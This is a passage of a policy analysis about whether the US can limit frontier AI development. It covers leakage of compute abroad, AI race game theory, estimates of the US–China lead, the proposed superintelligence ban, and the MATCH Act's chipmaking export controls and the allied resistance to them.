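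Studies of actual trade disagree more. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, compared the trade of countries that accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol with the trade of those that did not. The emissions from making the goods that committed countries imported from the others rose by about 8 per cent. This figure measures growth in imports, so it can't be read as a leakage rate. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence of a similar shift after the European Union began trading emission permits. This may be partly because Europe gave exposed industries many of their permits for free.

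Research on "pollution havens", countries that attract dirty industries with lax rules, has found clearer effects where regulation was costly. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American industries' trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. They estimated that, in the 20 industries regulation hit hardest, it increased net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the growth in trade. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals as the Clean Air Act brought stricter rules to some counties and not others. The affected firms increased their foreign assets by about 5 per cent and foreign output by about 9 per cent.

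Regulation does push some industrial activity abroad, but on this evidence most of the restricted activity stays. A larger share of AI development might move. Most of the environmental rules raised costs, while a chip ceiling would forbid some work outright, giving companies a much stronger reason to leave. Cement is also heavy and expensive to ship, whereas an engineer in California can run a training job in Malaysia over a network.

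The harm from leakage also differs between carbon and AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so a climate rule with 14 per cent leakage still delivers 86 per cent of its benefit. People who fear a catastrophe from AI worry mainly about the single most capable system. MIRI argues that one incautious project outside an agreement could cancel out the caution of every country inside it. On that view, a small amount of leakage to one strong laboratory is worse than a large amount spread among many weak ones, so the leakage rate alone doesn't measure the harm.

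But slowing the leading country can also slow its followers, and this effect is unusually strong in AI because foreign developers learn from American models. Even if computing power moved abroad, capability there could still grow more slowly than it would have without the limit.

### Data centres, researchers and customers

Companies have already trained models abroad when a rule made it hard at home, as Chinese developers did in South-East Asia until the November 2026 rental rule. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the tighter rules have left spare computing capacity in the region. An American company under a domestic ceiling could rent that capacity if the ceiling covered only data centres in the United States. The November rule avoids this weakness by applying based on where the customer is headquartered.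 A domestic limit could do the same, though a company might then move its headquarters.

Senator Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill published in March 2026, would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres. A moratorium alone would have encouraged developers to build abroad, so the bill would also have restricted exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards, leaving developers fewer places to build.

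Fewer AI researchers have moved from the United States to China than the well-known cases suggest. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China. But of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as the leading American laboratories and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the British research institute GovAI, concludes that a brain drain would be too slow to matter during a temporary slowdown.

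The 87 researchers stayed while the United States had the best-equipped laboratories and no limit. A strict limit would remove part of what kept them there. MIRI also warns that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of departures could give a foreign project disproportionate help. Qian's figures are therefore less reassuring about a long ban than about a mild slowdown.

Customers can switch to foreign models faster than researchers can emigrate. Chinese models are often cheap, and many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in US government tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tasks. If American models stopped improving, some customers would settle for a cheaper model that met their needs.

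However, Chinese companies start with much less revenue. Their six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that a slowdown would hurt American laboratories, but that Chinese ones would probably not gain all the lost revenue. Existing American models would remain on sale, and customers would have little reason to switch until someone offered something better or cheaper.

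Lost sales could still weaken political support for a limit. Companies that bear its costs would lobby to repeal it, and foreign companies that profit from it would urge their own governments not to adopt one.

### Limits on use and limits on supply

Leakage also depends on where in the supply chain the limit applies. Suppose factories make 100 units of AI chips a year and American developers normally buy 80. If a law prevents those developers from using more than 30, the factories still have 100 to sell. They can cut prices until foreign buyers take the 50 that American developers no longer buy, and the leakage rate for hardware approaches 100 per cent. Carbon rules have a similar effect on fuel, since a country that burns less oil makes it cheaper for everyone else.

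Foreign buyers might lack the electricity or data centres to use so many chips at once, but the licences that ByteDance and Alibaba sought for South-East Asia suggest that there would be enough demand.

A limit on what factories may make leaves no spare chips to sell. It affects Chinese, American and Emirati buyers alike, without their governments' consent. MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so the stock in countries outside an agreement would lose value each year. A government could also combine a limit on domestic use with export controls, which would keep the unused chips from going abroad if the controls covered every country with buyers, not only rivals.

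The American government can't impose a full supply limit by domestic law alone, because the essential factories and machines are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A supply limit would also lose some of its effect because it gives other manufacturers a reason to fill the gap. If Nvidia couldn't sell fast chips to anyone, developers around the world would consider buying from Huawei.

American critics of export controls have argued for years that the controls shift development abroad. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell warns of "designing out", in which foreign companies develop products without American technology and so escape American rules. He adds that lost foreign sales leave American chipmakers with less money for research. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American customers before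 exporting them.

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* makes a similar case. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. The paper cites Nvidia's $5.5 billion loss when the US government restricted the H20 in 2025, and forecasts that Huawei's 910C would match the H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. It wrongly describes the H20 as comparable to the H100, since the H20 does less than a sixth of the arithmetic.

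ITIF's own figures suggest that money is not Chinese chipmakers' main constraint. The Chinese government set up a $47.5 billion fund for the industry in 2024, after two others in the previous decade. Extra customers would help Huawei less than the critics imply as long as chipmaking machines and memory remain the bottlenecks.

ITIF itself prefers restricting chipmaking machines to restricting chips. It praises the joint American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on those machines because it's "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It wants them to slow China's progress while American companies keep selling chips such as the H20 there. But the same reasoning applies to a general limit, because foreign manufacturers can replace a missing chip design sooner than they can replace chipmaking machines.

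### The race argument

Even without leakage, a government may refuse to restrain its developers because it expects a rival to win. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this description may make the problem look harder than it is.

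Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. One believes the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds the technology first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Carlsmith gives these risks but not the values used here to calculate payoffs. Extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own country 1, and a world led by the rival 0.5. If neither rushes, the surviving world is worth 0.75, halfway between the last two. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. In the table, the rival sees the risks and values the same way from its own side. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

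| | B restrains itself | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 0.675, 0.675 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| A rushes | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.35 |

A does better by matching what B does. If B rushes, A gets 0.35 by rushing and 0.20 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 0.675 by also holding back and 0.50 by rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they think the others won't turn up. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 46 per cent chance that B will.

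The result is fairly robust to how much the countries dislike each other. Mutual restraint remains stable as long as A values a world led by B more than 11 per cent as much as one led by A. Below that, A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The result is much less robust to disagreement about the risk. If A thinks every risk in the example is a tenth as large, rushing while B holds back is worth 0.95 to A, and joint restraint only about 0.74. A government that thinks the danger is small will therefore race even if its rival has stopped. Carlsmith acknowledges this and adds that a government's assumptions can be self-fulfilling, because two countries that each expect the other to rush will both rush.

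The table treats the countries as equals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which one side can be ahead. Each of several teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

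Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *se* is no greater than Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of

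*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. If a domestic limit halved its lead, its safety level would fall to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise to 75 per cent.

In the model, with μ and enmity (*e*) both set to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Halving the enmity reduces the two-team figure to 42 per cent. If the two fully hostile teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent rather than 67, so knowledge can increase the risk. A government that widens its lead by hostile means may gain nothing, because doubling both the lead (Δ) and *e* leaves the safety level unchanged.

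The model gives decent support for the claim that a leader who loses ground will take more risks, but it can't be used to decide whether to pause. In the model, precautions only slow a team down. It leaves out the main reason people propose a pause, which is to gain time to discover better safety methods.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. Depending on the gap between the players, the prize for winning and the harm from losing control, both may pause, both may race, each may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. According to the newspaper, that last outcome ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, not when its supply of chips falls.

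### How large is the American lead?

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expected the next country to catch up within perhaps a couple of years. President Trump put the US lead well above six months, telling reporters in September 2026 that the United States led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

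Most measurements are closer to the lower figure. The Decoder reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Stanford University's annual AI Index, however, declared the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

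| Source of estimate | Date | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | about 6 months |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 data | "effectively closed" |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| President Trump | September 2026 | 12 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI, as ChinaTalk reports it | December 2026 | about 7 months on average |

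Stanford's index compared scores, while the other measurements show how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese one does now. Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in the index, but a small difference in score can correspond to many months if models are improving slowly on that test.

Those dates usually refer to public releases, and ChinaTalk thinks they understate the American lead by about two months because American companies keep their best models in-house for longer. The lead would then be about nine months. Tom's Hardware also expects the gap to reach nine months, but it attributes the growth to the chip rules and better defences against distillation. It notes that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American model scored 65.

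The lead can also be measured in more than one way. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, points out in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that some users need a capable model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission, and for them a Chinese model may be the leader. This matters for commerce, but how many months one country is ahead at the frontier remains the more relevant measure for a policy concerned with the most dangerous capabilities.

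But all these figures are for a world in which the United States has not slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* that a government considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be if it did slow down. That depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training materials.

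According to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by ChinaTalk, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead, leaving roughly the observed gap. The 13 months fit the earlier figure of twelvefold yearly growth in effective computing, since ln 16 ÷ ln 12 is about 1.1 years. The evidence on distillation is more limited and rests partly on DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model.

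Because capability grows with the logarithm of computing power, the United States could give up a lot of computing and lose relatively little ground. If American laboratories started with 16 units and Chinese ones with 1, a rule that halved the American total would reduce the American lead from four doublings to three. The United States would lose far more ground if the rule pushed development abroad.

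| Share of the lost computing that reaches China | World total | Lead from computing alone |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 17 units | 13.4 months |
| None | 9 units | 10.0 months |
| 10 per cent | 9.8 units | 7.2 months |
| 25 per cent | 11 units | 4.7 months |

A climate economist would consider a leakage rate of 10 per cent small, and here it barely changes the world total. But it nearly doubles the lead lost because of the rule, from about three months to six, because China starts with so little that 0.8 units is a large addition. A country that worries about its relative position therefore has more reason to prevent leakage than one that cares only about slowing AI development worldwide.

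### Spending the lead on safety

If a lead gives a country room to be careful, the country could deliberately use up the lead for that purpose, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, had made a related argument for racing ahead. It argued that a tight contest would force both sides to abandon caution, so every month of lead would help safety as well as national power.

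Suppose a country leads by *G* months and slows to a fraction *f* of its normal pace while its rival keeps going at full speed. The rival draws level after

*G* ÷ (1 − *f*) months

If a country with a seven-month lead slows to half speed while its rival keeps its pace, the rival catches up in 14 months. The country makes seven months' worth of progress in that time, gaining seven extra months for safety work. If it stops completely, the rival catches up in seven months, and the country still gains seven months. However much the country slows down, the time it can gain before its rival catches up equals its lead.

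Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this constraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he also holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he wants tighter controls on chips and distillation to widen that lead.

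A seven-month lead wouldn't cover a one-year delay, let alone a two-year one. Trump told reporters the lead was 12 to 18 months, which would cover one year, but he drew the opposite conclusion and told them the country would not be "putting on brakes".

ChinaTalk is more hopeful, because China might slow down too. If American laboratories released new models more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. If China fell to three-quarters of its normal pace while the United States went at half, a seven-month lead would last 28 months and leave 14 months for safety work, twice as much as if China kept its full pace. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could restrict its companies' computing power and probably stay ahead, even without an agreement. That is plausible for a modest slowdown, but nobody knows how far China's pace would fall, and Chinese developers could keep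 learning from the American models already on sale.

Qian doubts that a larger lead would persuade Americans to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. If the requirement is always to be further ahead, no measured lead will be enough.

Much AI regulation would reduce the American lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the measures most safety advocates currently want would set the United States back perhaps 1 to 2 per cent in its race with China. If that means 2 per cent of its computing power, the loss is worth about three days of progress by the conversion used above. But the estimate covers requirements such as testing, and a chip ceiling or a ban would be a much larger setback.

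### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most drastic American proposal for acting before other countries is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

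The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders defines the systems it covers by what they can do, and it includes systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). This avoids the loopholes of a chip threshold, but officials would have to wait until after training begins to test for deception, while they can count chips beforehand.

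ITIF (2026) responded that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that the ban would give China a decisive lead and deprive Americans of better medicine and lower costs, without removing the dangers. This objection is strong against a permanent ban by one country, but it is weaker against a short pause because Chinese developers depend on American models and chips.

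ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The domestic pause would start without waiting for those agreements. When critics objected to this, Casar replied that no other industry relies on companies to set limits based on how much risk they are willing to take. That is a good answer to people who prefer voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address what China would do before an agreement is reached.

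Sanders himself compared the problem to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). The comparison supports much of ITIF's point, since Reagan and Gorbachev each gave up missiles on condition that the other did. The existing American lead might last through a pause of several months while a new department wrote its rules, if the department worked quickly. But a permanent ban would outlast any lead that anyone has measured or claimed.

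## Pressing other countries to match a rule

A government that doesn't want to act alone can press other governments to adopt its rule. The United States has done this with chipmaking machines for most of a decade. These machines are a good test of such pressure because China can't yet replace the most important ones, and the main foreign suppliers, the Netherlands and Japan, are American allies. But the aim has always been to deny advanced chips to China, and the United States has never asked the Dutch or the Japanese to join it in giving up such chips.

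### From persuasion to sanctions

Governments usually begin with persuasion. Officials share intelligence, appeal to common interests and offer favours. This works to the extent that the other government agrees with them or values the relationship. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and no Chinese factory is known to have received one since.

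If persuasion fails, a state can claim that its own law covers goods made abroad. The United States does this through its foreign direct product rule. The rule covers products that a foreign company makes directly with controlled US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology, if the products are going to a destination or customer that the rule names. The company then needs an American licence, even if the products never enter the United States.

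A companion rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts. For most goods going to China, it applies only when controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of the value. If a Dutch machine worth €60 million contained €6 million of such parts, their share would be 10 per cent, and the rule would not cover the machine unless officials lowered the limit.

These claims have force because chip factories can't run without American tools and design software. When the United States extended the rule to chips made for Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the company that September without Taiwan's government having to change any law.

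A state can also withhold supplies directly, which works as long as the buyer has no substitute. ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, for example, need lasers that wear out, and one of the main suppliers is Cymer, an American company that ASML owns. The US government could let Cymer sell lasers only for machines that stay out of China.

The pressure a state can exert through import restrictions depends on the size of its market. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian one, had helped the Soviet Union obtain milling equipment for quieter submarine propellers. Japan quickly toughened its export law, and in 1988 the US Congress banned imports from both companies for three years.

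Financial sanctions reach furthest. The United States can freeze a company's assets or cut it off from banks that handle dollars, and even a company with no American parts or customers may need dollars.

### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to in 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking machines to China, but Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell theirs. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms. Japan and the Netherlands then introduced export licensing rules, neither of which named China. Japan's rule took effect that July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rule followed in September and covered some machines that deposit thin films, along with ASML's better immersion machines (the NXT:2000i and above), which print circuits with deep-ultraviolet light that passes through a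 layer of water.

The agreement left out ASML's two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which factories can still use to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over sales of these models to advanced Chinese factories, however few American parts the machines contained, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licenses for both models, so ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

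The agreement also placed few limits on servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including machines the companies can no longer sell there. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to do this work.

These machines need constant servicing, so ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, keep staff at customers' factories to calibrate equipment and replace parts. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without this help. If they are right, a ban on servicing would reduce China's existing capacity, while a ban on sales only prevents it from adding more.

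### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would close these gaps. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and senators introduced a companion bill. The MATCH Act targets China and a few other "countries of concern", including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Officials would have 60 days to list the machines and factories covered. A machine qualifies unless a country of concern makes it in high volume and about as well as the market leader. The original text also names all immersion lithography machines, however precise, and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an early amendment dropped the blanket ban on one of these, cryogenic etching tools.

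The factories include all those in China that make advanced chips, and every site belonging to five Chinese companies: Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The original bill also covers Chinese toolmakers and companies with joint ventures or research agreements with any of these. Existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run are exempt.

Meanwhile, diplomats would ask the supplier countries to adopt matching controls. After 90 days, officials would report to Congress on the talks and on what incentives might help. After 150 days, they would have to certify that every supplier country had complied, or list those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching rules.

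After that, the United States would itself impose its controls on the listed countries' machines. It could claim jurisdiction over any machine that has controlled American content or contains a chip presumed to have been made with US technology. Since modern machines contain many chips, the second test alone would probably cover almost all of them. Officials could also restrict what buyers do with essential American components.

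If an ally later adopted equal controls, the United States could lift its own, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. An ally could therefore choose which government restricted its companies, but it could not avoid the restrictions. The Netherlands accepted much the same bargain over the two older ASML models.

The terms have changed since April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) replaced the policy of refusing licences with a presumption of refusal. It also required a licence for servicing, without dictating whether that licence should be granted. The lead sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, then offered a version for the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gave allies more time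 to match the rule.

| | Introduced in April | Offered for the defence bill in June |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list machines and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Licences for covered machines | refused | presumed refused |
| Servicing at covered factories | licences refused | licence required |
| Expiry | after 5 years | after 5 years |

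The June version also says that it does not direct officials to adopt controls stricter in practice than the allies' own. ChinaTalk expects the act to make American controls almost impossible to change, but both versions would expire after five years.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would probably include the MATCH Act and two other chip bills. American Compass, a conservative think tank that campaigned for all three, considered the Senate's version of the MATCH Act stronger than the House committee's. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bills.

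On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle to including them by giving his approval, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not published the final text by the next day, so it was unclear which deadline allies would face. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades. If Trump signed it on 31 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August.

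### The allies' objections

The Dutch government has formally rejected the act, citing its sovereignty and the cost to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg. He says he shares the aim of keeping dangerous technology from being misused, and his dispute with Washington is mainly about who decides on the controls.

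ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The damage could spread to its German suppliers, the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. European officials who took their concerns to the White House were told the bill was Congress's idea. Senator Pete Ricketts, its main sponsor in the Senate, said he would not change it to protect European industry.

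American negotiators have already made a concession on servicing. ASML and others would need American permission to maintain restricted machines, instead of being banned outright from doing so. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said this did not change his government's position, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, citing a Bloomberg report. The concession might save some maintenance income, but it wouldn't restore sales of new machines, and American officials could refuse permission.

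Another objection is that pressure would make China replace foreign suppliers sooner. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese factories would probably keep running without ASML and Tokyo Electron, because most of the engineers who service those companies' machines in China are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers, and unauthorised copies of parts are already common. Chinese etching and deposition tools are almost good enough for advanced chips, but they are probably slower and hard to make in sufficient numbers.

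The objection about substitution is fairly convincing for etching tools but much less so for the lithography machines that ASML makes. Tom's Hardware notes that China has no domestic immersion machine in volume production, and that nobody has confirmed that its best candidate, the SSA/800-10W, is in use.

The bill's supporters reply that unequal rules move sales from American companies to foreign ones without depriving China of much. In debates over carbon rules, this kind of shift is called leakage. Representative Baumgartner's office promises a "level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Representative Goodlander's office presents the deadline as leverage for negotiators in *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Šefčovič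 maintains that European controls work and that "there is no leakage".

The sponsors' fairness argument is strongest where American and foreign companies sell competing tools. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition tools, so a Chinese factory that can't buy from the American companies may buy from Tokyo Electron. No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so ASML's sales to China don't take business from an American rival. Those sales may still help China make advanced chips, but that is an argument about security rather than fairness.

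ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China brings in as much as a quarter of some allied companies' income. ASML's share must be lower in 2026, because its entire Chinese business, including new machines, is about a fifth of its revenue.

IO+ also reports the complaint that the United States asks allies to give up Chinese customers while it still sells AI chips to China. Eastland puts Nvidia's revenue from weaker chips sold in the region at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, and since January American officials have been willing to consider licences for the much faster H200. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills being considered alongside the MATCH Act, would partly address the complaint by blocking sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia has already stopped selling the H200 there. But until Congress acts, the Dutch can point out that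 Washington is asking them to pass a law while it relies on licensing decisions itself.

### What Europe and China could do in return

Sjoerdsma has said that if the act passes, his government will consider how to resist its application. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The annex covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the EU would have to add the MATCH Act before the statute applied to it.

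The statute has not given companies much protection so far. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated the list, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it couldn't risk losing access to American finance. ASML would be in a similar position if the EU added the MATCH Act to the list. It would break European law by complying with the act, but if it refused, it could lose its American components and customers, which are worth more to it than its Chinese business.

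The EU also has an anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, which allows it to answer economic pressure with tariffs or limits on public contracts and investment. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that "all European Union instruments remain available" but that France would not react impulsively. President Emmanuel Macron called for solidarity with any member state under economic pressure, without naming the United States. Such retaliation could be costly for American companies, but the EU would risk a wider trade conflict over one company's sales.

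China can retaliate more powerfully by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many other products. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within two months some Western and Japanese carmakers had halted production lines for lack of magnets. In July, as part of a deal to restore supplies, the United States lifted restrictions it had placed on chip-design software in May.

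That October China announced its own version of the American rules on foreign-made goods. It claimed control over products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, and planned to review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. The next month China suspended these rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones. This was the second time in five months that Chinese pressure had helped change American export controls.

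Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China responded with hostility when the three chip bills advanced in July. China could retaliate against the Netherlands too. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and China stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order about seven weeks after issuing it. A small supplier country can therefore face pressure from both the United States and China. In November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, went to Beijing, said his government was working to stop the MATCH Act, and signed a declaration reaffirming talks with China on export controls.

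### When economic pressure changes policy

The best-known study of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), covers episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores. A product of 9 or more counts as a success, which requires at least a 3 on both scales. By this measure, sanctions succeeded about a third of the time.

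| Aim of the sanctions | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| A change of regime | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| All | 204 | 34% |

The political scientist Robert Pape thought such figures far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined an earlier edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of those successes, or about 4 per cent of the cases, and argued that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the others. He also excluded trade disputes, which removes some of the cases most like an argument over ASML.

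Both counts may miss the easiest successes, because a government that expects to lose from sanctions may give in at the first hint of them, and the episode may never enter a database. The MATCH Act is designed to work this way, as a threat with a deadline, so the record of imposed sanctions probably understates its chance of success.

Hufbauer and colleagues also found that friends comply more readily than adversaries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner explained why in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). A country that expects more conflict with the one pressing it worries that any concession will weaken it next time, so it resists even when that is expensive. An ally has less reason to fear this. Governments therefore tend to sanction their adversaries most often and get the least from them.

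Conditions favour American pressure on the Netherlands and Japan. Both are allies, their toolmakers depend on American components, and the United States is asking for a modest change to controls they already have. Their conduct in 2019, 2023 and 2024 suggests that they would probably object, negotiate over details and then comply, much as Japan did after the Toshiba affair. The 51 per cent success rate for modest demands therefore likely understates the chance that they would comply, though the MATCH Act goes further than the earlier controls did and European opposition is firmer than it was in 2023.

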